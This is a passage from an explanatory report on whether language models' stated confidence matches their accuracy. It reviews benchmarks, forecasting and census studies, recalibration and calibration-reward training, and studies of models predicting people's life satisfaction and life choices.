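A tester can check this figure by weighting the outcomes in the same way. If the pharmacist ends up more satisfied and has more of the goods on the list, but her mood is no better, her weighted outcome is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Across many people told "78%", the weighted outcomes should average 0.78.

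The strongest argument for weighting is that a person who has to choose will weigh the standards anyway, and it is better to do so openly. The objection is that surveys can show that the 90%, 70% or 60% estimate was wrong, but can't do this for the weights. Swapping the weights for life satisfaction and the objective list lowers the total to 69%. If the pharmacist would move only for a chance of at least 75%, her decision depends on the weights. Taking the weights from a poll of philosophers would again treat the popularity of a view as its probability of being correct.

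The combined figure also doesn't show which probabilities produced it. Probabilities of 100%, 60% and 50% give the same 78%, although they describe a different future.

Scoring each standard separately seems the best place to start, because it keeps the information needed for the other two responses. If the assistant gives all three probabilities, the pharmacist can look only at the standard she cares about or combine them using her own weights. She can't tell from the 78% alone that the assistant had assigned a 40% chance to her having no more friendship, health and knowledge than before.

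## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Language models' confidence is usually too high on average when they are tested on claims that are easier to check than claims about the pharmacist's life. The size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model and on how hard the questions are.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, including trivia, school science, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. They asked the models for the probability that each answer was right. The models were overconfident, averaging 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

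Errors on some tests were much larger than that average, in both directions. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles from a law school entrance test but stated 86% confidence. On reading questions from a college entrance test, it was right 93% of the time but stated only 79% confidence. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

Logic puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then estimates how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age already reached or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

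US life tables give the true probabilities of a man dying at each age, so we can assess a guess about when he will die without waiting for his death. His chance of dying at a given age is his chance of surviving to that age times the chance that a man that age dies before his next birthday. If 60% of 25-year-old men reach 80 and 6% of those die before turning 81, then 3.6% die at 80. If the figures for 79 and 81 are similar, a guess of 80 has about an 11% chance of being within one year.

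With the one-year margin, the models' guesses had an average chance of 9.6% of being close enough, but their stated confidence was 34.2%. With the 20-year margin, the true chance was 92.0% and their stated confidence was 80.5%. The true chance rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version to the easiest, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models.

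| LifeEval averages | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed ages about equally well, with averages close to the best possible 56.8%. They differed in how well their confidence followed the quality of their guesses. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the chat models, averaged 80% confidence and barely lowered it for harder questions.

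Some of the reasoning models may have recalled the life tables from memory. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but almost none in answers from the two Claude reasoning models. Those two still had lower calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model, so memory can't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration.

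LifeEval resembles a wellbeing test more than a quiz does, because even a perfect forecaster would often have to state a middling probability. LifeEval is still easier than a wellbeing test in one respect, because the model needs only age and sex to look up the right figure in a table, and no comparable table exists for the pharmacist's situation.

The o3 model was underconfident on four of the six question sets, by as much as 22 points. On the other two, its confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy.

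### Better or worse than calibrated guessing

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote the 200 questions of Confidence Bench to tempt models into different kinds of mistake. A quarter of them require the model to picture a physical situation, such as what happens to a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Others ask for exact calculations or for a particular word from a well-known book. The last quarter are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

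Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score of the 15 models, 0.103. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and honestly stated 25% would expect a score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Five of the models did worse than that. One was Claude Opus 4.1, although it got 67% of the answers right.

This comparison favours the random guesser. Each forecaster is scored on its confidence in its own answers, and it is easier to predict whether a random guesser's answers are right, because three-quarters of them are wrong. A more informative baseline for each model is a version of itself that always states its average accuracy as its confidence. For a model that is right 67.3% of the time, that baseline would score 0.673 × 0.327 = 0.220.

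| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.1 beat this benchmark, so its confidence gave some information about which answers were right. Flash-Lite did far worse than if it had given 55% confidence every time. Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro got its good score largely by being right more often, and Opus 4.6 by being better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

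The human tester was better at this than either of them and had the lowest ECE, at 0.053. But the tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence of how people in general compare with models.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117. At the high setting it scored 0.121, and the difference from the standard setting is well within the variation between runs.

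### Results from the second half of 2026

Some newer models are close to calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, about whether a portrait was a real photograph. In the July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Both had better Brier scores than any model tested in June.

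GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions. In one condition, it gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those averaged 94.5%, and about 94.8% of them were right. But of the 20 answers it gave confidence in the 80s, 13 (65%) were right.

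The same model was almost perfectly calibrated about portraits but overconfident by 16 points about questions, so a developer can't test a model's calibration once and rely on the result everywhere.

On some tasks, the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy is reversed. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which of several answers came from a teenager. The Gemini and Grok models and GPT-4o were wrong more often when they were more confident, so a user who trusted only their most confident judgments would have done worse than one who ignored their confidence. The task is narrow, but like much personal advice, it involves inferring something about a person from what they write.

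The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to resolve 87 open research problems. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved nine problems (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while stating "10%" every time would have scored 0.092.

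The model's probabilities were far too high, but it tended to give higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, where random confidence would score about 0.5.

### Outcomes for individual people

The 2024 census study by Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models' forecasts about people, whose outcomes stay uncertain however good the model is. The models received ten facts about an American, such as age, sex and place of birth, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. These models are now several generations old.

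The researchers first measured each model's confidence using the token probabilities of the two possible answers. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, put most people's chance of a high income near 50%, so they overstated the uncertainty. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points before this training and overconfident by 22 points after it. Both versions were equally good at ranking people by their chance of a high income.

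Asking for a number instead of using token probabilities helped most of the instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and its Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.16. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so stating "37%" for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.23, which is slightly better than the model's token probabilities but clearly worse than its stated numbers. Llama 3 70B improved less, with its ECE falling only from 0.27 to 0.25.

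Even the best of these language models did worse than a conventional prediction model trained on 1.5 million census records, which had a Brier score of 0.13 and almost no calibration error. In another of the study's tasks, the language models were consistently worse than a simple linear model at ranking people by how likely they were to have changed address.

The errors also differed between groups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B's estimates of the chance of a high income averaged 17 points lower for Black people than for Asian people with the same actual chance. Most other models showed much smaller differences.

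*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) repeated this kind of test on more data sets and again found that the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated but useful for ranking people. The probabilities were often too high for everyone or too low for everyone, rather than too extreme at both ends. A tester with outcome data can correct a uniform error fairly easily. Both studies predate the models of 2026, which may behave differently.

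### Missing information

A user who asks about a job offer leaves out most of what matters. A calibrated assistant should be less confident when it knows less about the user, and its estimate should move closer to the rate for people in general.

Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten facts about each person. Both versions of the model were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. But the instruction-tuned version still gave widely spread probabilities when it had only someone's race and place of birth, which are weak grounds for judging income.

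Tests on medical questions provide newer but less direct evidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81%. The researchers then added a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. This barely changed most models' confidence, which the researchers count as a failure to recognise uncertainty. However, the note removed no information from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence.

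Their second experiment, which replaced the correct option with one stating that there was insufficient information to answer, had more worrying results. GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time. GPT-4o picked a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 43% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 19%.

This experiment removed an answer choice, not a fact about the patient. A doctor who didn't see the right treatment on the list might also pick the closest option. A better test for wellbeing claims would hide facts from the assistant, such as whether the pharmacist's friends live in the new city, and compare its confidence with the outcomes at each level of detail.

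### Forecasts of real events

A job change is also a future event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models' predictions of future events, using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on elections, sports, prices and other events. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate.

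Murphy's formula shows where the remaining error came from. For Claude Opus, Li and colleagues report a miscalibration of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215:

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

Perfect recalibration would therefore have improved the score by only 0.012. The bigger problem was that the forecasts barely separated events that happened from events that didn't. Similarly, an assistant could give probabilities about job changes that are roughly right on average but hardly be able to tell who will benefit.

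Newer models were no better at this. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. Some questions weren't forecasts for the newer models because they had been settled before the models' training data ended. For Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran until January 2026, this was true of at least 480 of its 1,152 questions in this group. Opus 4.1 had the best score of all even though its training data ended in March 2025, so memory of the outcomes doesn't explain all of the models' advantage over the base rate.

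The study did not compare the models with human forecasters or the market's own prices, and it can't show how much a web search would have helped. In the benchmark of public events described earlier, the best model without search also did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

### Why confidence goes wrong

One suspected cause is training on human approval. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure even if it isn't right more often. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility. The token probabilities in the census study are consistent with this explanation, because only the instruction-tuned versions were generally overconfident. But instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't show that training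 on approval caused the overconfidence.

Grading can also reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost a third of a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 25%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest a related reason for their results, that models learn to give an answer because they train mostly on questions that have one.

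*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment that supports part of this argument. The experiment rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for right answers to mathematics problems, so the training did not encourage it to state its confidence accurately. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) there hardly changed, from 0.34 to 0.32, and its ECE on general questions worsened from 0.47 to 0.52.

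A model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will show the hard–easy effect, even if it has no bias toward high confidence. For example, if its confidence is always halfway between 70% and its true chance of being right, it will be 45% confident when that chance is 20% and 80% confident when it is 90%. Whether a tester finds overconfidence or underconfidence therefore depends on how hard the chosen questions are. Michael and colleagues see this as the main parallel with people, whose confidence is also a noisy guide to their accuracy.

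Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. This would help explain such a weak response, because a model can be as committed to its answer on a hard question as on an easy one.

### Rescaling confidence after the fact

If a developer knows that claims made at 90% confidence come true 70% of the time, the simplest repair is to replace "90%" with "70%". Temperature scaling and Platt scaling do this with a smooth formula, so they also cover confidence levels with few claims. For a claim with probability p, the temperature scaling described earlier amounts to dividing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another:

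new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The added constant b matters when a model is usually wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to claims that come true 20% of the time. Raising T moves 90% towards 50%, but no value of T takes it below 50%. With a = 0.2 and b = −1.8, Platt scaling turns 90% into 20%. It also turns 50% into 14% and 99% into 29%, so the corrected forecasts keep their order but cover a much narrower range.

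Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared such methods on labels that are more like wellbeing reports than quiz answers are. They tested eight models on 14 qualities that people had rated in texts, such as politeness, offensiveness and emotional tone. Each model scored each text from 0 to 100 and stated the probability that its score was close enough to the human rating, for example within 10 points.

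The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECE) between 0.34 and 0.54. GPT-5-mini's scores came closest to ranking the texts as the human ratings did, but its ECE was 0.47. Some of the apparent error may come from noise in the human ratings, which the audit uses as ground truth.

Platt scaling greatly reduced ECE, to below 0.03 in ten of the 16 combinations of model and confidence method tested and to 0.04 or less in the other six. It also moved the corrected forecasts into a narrow range near the base rate, which Wang, Deng and Yang call a collapse of resolution. They argue that Platt scaling improves ECE without making the confidence more useful, and they prefer temperature scaling because it keeps forecasts spread out.

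Their own table points the other way. These are the figures for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence:

| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.157 |

Platt scaling beat temperature scaling on both measures in all 16 combinations. Its Brier scores improved each time, which we would not expect if it had discarded useful information. After temperature scaling, 15 of the 16 Brier scores were between 0.247 and 0.258, about what a forecaster gets by always saying "50%". We would expect this if the models were usually wrong, since temperature scaling could lower their confidence no further than 50%.

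Platt scaling did pull the forecasts towards the base rate, but it probably revealed their lack of resolution rather than caused it. As long as a is positive, the formula keeps every forecast in the same order, so it can't make a model worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. If the original "95%" and "70%" claims came true about equally often, the formula gives them nearly the same probability, which is less striking for a user but more accurate.

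Wang, Deng and Yang also tried a method that needs no human ratings. They trained a small model on GPT-5-nano's scores and stated confidence, and used the small model's probabilities instead. This lowered the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.23 and the average Brier score from 0.38 to 0.25. Platt scaling lowered them to 0.02 and 0.16, but required up to 1,000 human-rated texts for each data set.

Their case study shows that using uncorrected confidence as a filter can make an estimate less accurate. GPT-5-nano rated how strongly sentences from US central bank minutes leaned towards higher interest rates, and the researchers measured how these ratings moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. It fell to 0.026 when they kept only sentences on which the model was more than 90% confident.

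For wellbeing claims, all of these corrections except the last would need outcomes from earlier users. They would also fit only the mix of cases used to produce them. If most of those users were choosing between two good jobs, the corrected assistant could still be badly overconfident about someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, because its confidence falls too little as questions get harder. Developers should therefore test the corrected assistant on new people, including those facing the hardest kinds of decisions.

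### Training with a proper score as reward

Developers can instead train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. One method, which Wang, Luo and colleagues tested, gives the model a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where c is its stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

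If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals q, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then q², so the model also gets more reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Deliberately giving bad answers because they are easy to be calibrated about would not increase its reward.

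The reward worked, but much less well on new kinds of question. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training, all on mathematics problems.

| Training | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| The same, after practice with varied confidence | 0.09 | 0.18 |

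Wang, Luo and colleagues trace part of the remaining error to how the model expressed confidence before training. Like the models that Dai and Wang tested on the 0–100 scale, Qwen3-8B relied on a few high numbers and gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 50%. The training method rewards or penalises only the confidence levels the model gives, so a model that almost always answers "95%" seldom gets feedback on answering "30%". Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the push away from a dominant number is proportional to how often the model gives any other number.

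Their remedy, in the last row of the table, first trains the model on examples with confidence spread across the whole scale. They had the model answer each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 attempts that were right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of (60% + 100%)/2 = 80% and each wrong one gets (60% + 0%)/2 = 30%. Across all 50, the targets average 60%, which matches the model's success rate on the question.

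After the full procedure, the model answered 46% of the general questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 46% confidence every time. Without the practice stage it scored 0.31, worse than it would have done with a constant forecast.

The general questions were mostly trivia and reading comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show whether calibration learned in mathematics would carry over to advice about people's lives. Training directly on wellbeing claims would be slow. A computer can check 50 answers to a mathematics problem in seconds, but the pharmacist can take the job only once, and the outcome won't be known until a year later.

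## How well language models judge people's wellbeing

Researchers have tested how accurately language models judge people's life satisfaction, their choices between lives, and their symptoms of depression, but rarely whether the models' confidence in these judgments is justified. The studies of life satisfaction and life choices described below measured only accuracy. The main study of depression also examined the model's confidence, but didn't directly compare its probabilities with how often its judgments were right. Models are often overconfident on other tasks and may well be overconfident here too, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

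### Guessing life satisfaction from a profile

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, now several generations old, on World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were given a written profile of each person and guessed that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each profile contained up to 46 facts, including income, health, marital status and how much freedom the person felt they had.

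For comparison, the researchers fitted two ordinary regression models to 80% of the people and tested every method on the other 20%. Both regressions missed by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B missed by 1.57, and Gemma 3 27B, the worst of the four, missed by 1.80.

If answers follow a bell curve, someone who always guesses the mean will miss by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Within income groups in this survey, the standard deviation is about 2.17 points, so a forecaster who knew only each person's income group could expect to miss by about 1.7 points. Compared with that rough baseline, GPT and Llama gained a little accuracy from the other facts, and Gemma gained none. If the answers are as repeatable as those in the large American survey described earlier, even a forecaster who knew each person's true satisfaction would miss by about 0.9 points.

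The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to about 51,000 people's actual answers, while the language models were given none. A chat assistant advising the pharmacist would usually have no such answers either.

All the methods made their largest errors on people who rated their lives 4 or lower. That is worrying if the aim is to find people who are struggling, but it isn't a sign of miscalibration. Any sensible forecaster guesses near the middle when the evidence is weak, and so misses the extremes. Testing calibration requires grouping people by their predicted ratings instead of the ratings they gave, as this comparison does.

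Other errors are harder to excuse. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and perceived freedom. They also missed most of the differences between countries. Adjusted for personal circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than the models predicted, and people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe were less satisfied.

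Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training data that contains little writing from those places. People's answers there may also be harder for anyone to predict, though that wouldn't explain why the models were consistently too optimistic about several African countries. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its errors there shrank, but its predictions for Latin America changed too. An assistant could therefore be right on average worldwide but consistently wrong for users in one country, and correcting for that country might change its advice elsewhere.

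The researchers also suspected that the models rely on how similar two descriptions sound. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers linking one absurd experience, such as listening to unicorn voices, to higher satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to lower satisfaction. They then asked about five experiences whose wording fell between the two. The predictions from GPT, Llama and Gemma changed gradually with the wording, while Claude's barely changed. A person with no other information might do the same, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models fill gaps in their information than of a mistake. But a model that fills gaps this way could easily treat "happy" and "satisfied" as the same thing.

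### Why narrow predictions don't prove overconfidence

Powdthavee, who co-wrote that study, tested six newer models in September 2026 in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*. The models received the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and predicted each person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Their predictions varied much less than people's answers. The middle column below gives the standard deviation within income groups, averaged over ten groups.

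| | Spread within income groups | Variation a best guess with this spread would explain |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 2.17 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 17% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 57% |

Good best guesses vary less than the outcomes they predict, so models whose guesses make people look more alike than they are are not necessarily overconfident. Suppose 100 people have identical profiles, and half answer 5 while the other half answer 9. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 7 for everyone, so the guesses have no spread, while the answers have a standard deviation of 2.

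Whether the forecaster is overconfident depends on how uncertain it is about the 7. A forecaster that gives a 50% chance to a 5 and a 50% chance to a 9 is perfectly calibrated, while one that is 90% sure each person will answer between 6 and 8 is very overconfident. Powdthavee asked only for a single whole number, so both forecasters would have looked the same in his data.

The general rule is that

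variance of answers = variance of best guesses + average variance around them.

The last column of the table follows from this. An ideal forecaster's predictions would have the same spread as Claude's, 0.90, if its information explained about 17% of the variation in people's answers, since (0.90/2.17)² is about 0.17. Powdthavee points out that linear regressions fitted to the survey itself also gave predictions that varied too little.

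Gemini's predictions have the spread closest to that of people's real answers, but that spread may be too wide. If the predictions are best guesses, the profiles would have to explain 57% of the variation in people's answers to justify it. Judging by their average error, the regressions in the earlier study seem to have explained well under half. However, the prompt told the models to answer as the person "would most likely answer". A model might take that as a request to imitate a person, including their unpredictability, in which case its predictions should match the real spread of 2.17. The study also kept each company's default randomness settings, which may account for some of the differences between models.

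All six models' predictions varied most among the poorest people, as did life satisfaction in the survey. Life satisfaction varied about 45% more than average in the lowest of ten income groups and about 15% less than average in the seventh. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed, so other facts, perhaps including employment and material hardship, must have been enough to produce it.

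A calibrated model would also need to be less certain about each poor person. Predictions that vary more across a group don't show this, because a model could give two poor people very different ratings and be far too sure of both.

### The missing test

Testers could settle the question by asking the model for a probability for each possible answer. For one profile, a model might give 10% to a 5, 20% to a 6, 30% to a 7, 25% to an 8 and 15% to a 9. The tester can score the whole set with the continuous ranked probability score described earlier.

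The tester can also check calibration directly. This model gives a 70% chance of an answer of 7 or more, so the tester would count what share of people given that figure answered 7 or more. The same check works for low ratings, where mistakes probably matter most.

The formula above gives another check. If Claude's best guesses have a standard deviation of 0.90 within income groups, the probabilities around each guess should have a standard deviation of about 1.97, because 0.90² + 1.97² is about 2.17². If Claude's probabilities were typically only one point wide, it would be overconfident.

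This test would take little work. The survey answers already exist, so nobody has to wait a year for them, and the models already choose from ten numbers. If a model's developer makes token probabilities available, the tester could read off the probability of each number without changing the prompt. It would be worth also asking the model to state the probabilities in words, because the two methods often disagree.

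A fair comparison would be a forecaster that makes the same prediction for everyone in a country, based on the share of people who gave each answer in an earlier survey there. A model that can't beat this forecaster provides little information about individuals, even if it is calibrated. The tester should also use answers collected after the models' training ended, since the current data come from 2017 to 2022 and their results have been public for years.

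Even then, the test would cover only how satisfied people are now, while the pharmacist wants to know how she will feel after a change. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call predicting changes over time a natural next step.

### Predicting which life people would choose

Researchers can also study what models know about wellbeing by testing whether they can predict what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had Americans read pairs of short life stories and pick the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered someone's work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the job was stressful. The sample, weighted to resemble US adults, contained 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

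They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4 and told it to answer as an adult American. They did this before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have learned those results in training. The correlations below come from the study. People chose each story about equally often overall, so a correlation of r means agreement about (1 + r)/2 of the time.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
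|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than another person's choice did. But the other person was choosing for themselves, with their own tastes and lapses of attention, and wasn't asked to predict anything. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understands people better than they understand each other.

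A model can match a person's choice more often than another person would, just by always naming the more popular story. Suppose 71% of people pick one story and 29% pick the other, which is the average split that Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate. The model will then match a random person 71% of the time, while two random people will match only 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%, of the time.

GPT-5.4 seems good at predicting which of two stories most people prefer. The researchers estimate that it picks the one most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons first, though the standard error on both figures is about 12 points. The values implied by its answers were also similar to people's. When the researchers converted the appeal of each of the 28 basic stories into an equivalent amount of income, the amounts based on the model's direct answers rose one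 for one with those based on people's answers.

Giving the model details about each person changed its choices but did not bring them much closer to the person's own. The researchers told the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and the importance of a long life. With all these details, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned answers. An assistant with this weakness could read everything the pharmacist wrote and still mostly tell her what a typical American would want.

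The main study recorded choices without probabilities, so it measured only accuracy. In a preliminary check of 2,500 pairs, the researchers used GPT-4o's token probabilities to measure its certainty, which had a median of about 93%. In the main data, its choices agreed with people's only about 64% of the time. The 93% was the model's probability of giving a particular answer when told to speak as an American. The researchers didn't ask it how likely a given person was to agree, so the gap between the two figures doesn't establish that it was overconfident. Asking that question and scoring the replies against the 29,748 choices would test the model's calibration.

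### Choosing a life and benefiting from it

A perfect score on that test wouldn't show that the model can predict what is good for people. The participants spent a couple of minutes on each pair and never lived either life. A desire theorist might count their choices as evidence of what would be good for them, at least if they understood the options, but a hedonist would want to know how each life felt.

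Suppose 70% of people in the pharmacist's position would take the drug company job, but only 50% of those who take it are more satisfied a year later. An assistant that estimates a 70% chance of someone taking the job is calibrated about what people choose, but if it tells her she has a 70% chance of being more satisfied if she takes the job, it is overconfident by 20 points. A model trained on what people write about their hopes and plans could easily give the first figure when asked for the second. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet be certain whether the model picks up people's preferences or biases that look like preferences.

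People make choices partly by predicting how they will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In the German panel study described earlier, widowed people had underestimated their later life satisfaction, and newly married people had overestimated theirs. A model that accurately predicts people's choices will reproduce any forecasting mistakes that influence those choices.

The widows' average error of 0.63 points is what remains after overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so individual widows may have been wrong by much more. It therefore isn't comparable with the 1.37 to 1.80 points by which the regressions and language models missed in the study of 64 countries. The panel also asked people for a single expected rating, so it is another study of accuracy. To learn whether people are overconfident about their own futures, researchers would have to ask a newly widowed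 person how likely it is that she will rate her life 6 or more in five years. For a fair comparison, they would have to ask an AI the same question.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient can't speak, doctors often ask a relative, called a surrogate, what the patient would want. Tests of surrogates provide a human baseline for judging someone else's preferences. Researchers usually describe hypothetical situations to a patient who can still answer and have the surrogate guess the answers separately. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

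Surrogates are right more often than not. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) collected studies of situations involving cognitive impairment. The median rate of agreement in these studies was 71%, and the middle half of the results fell between 64% and 75%.

Even those figures can overstate surrogates' accuracy, because some choices are easy to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) reports on 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been slightly more accurate.

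Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Surrogates also said "yes" for 97.5% of patients, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. An AI that predicts wishes or wellbeing also needs to be compared with always guessing the most common answer.

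The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes in advance helps surrogates judge them accurately. One study of 50 pairs in the dementia review linked earlier discussions to much better accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions didn't significantly improve accuracy but did make surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. If that is right, discussions may make surrogates more willing to answer without making their answers better, which could lead to overconfidence.

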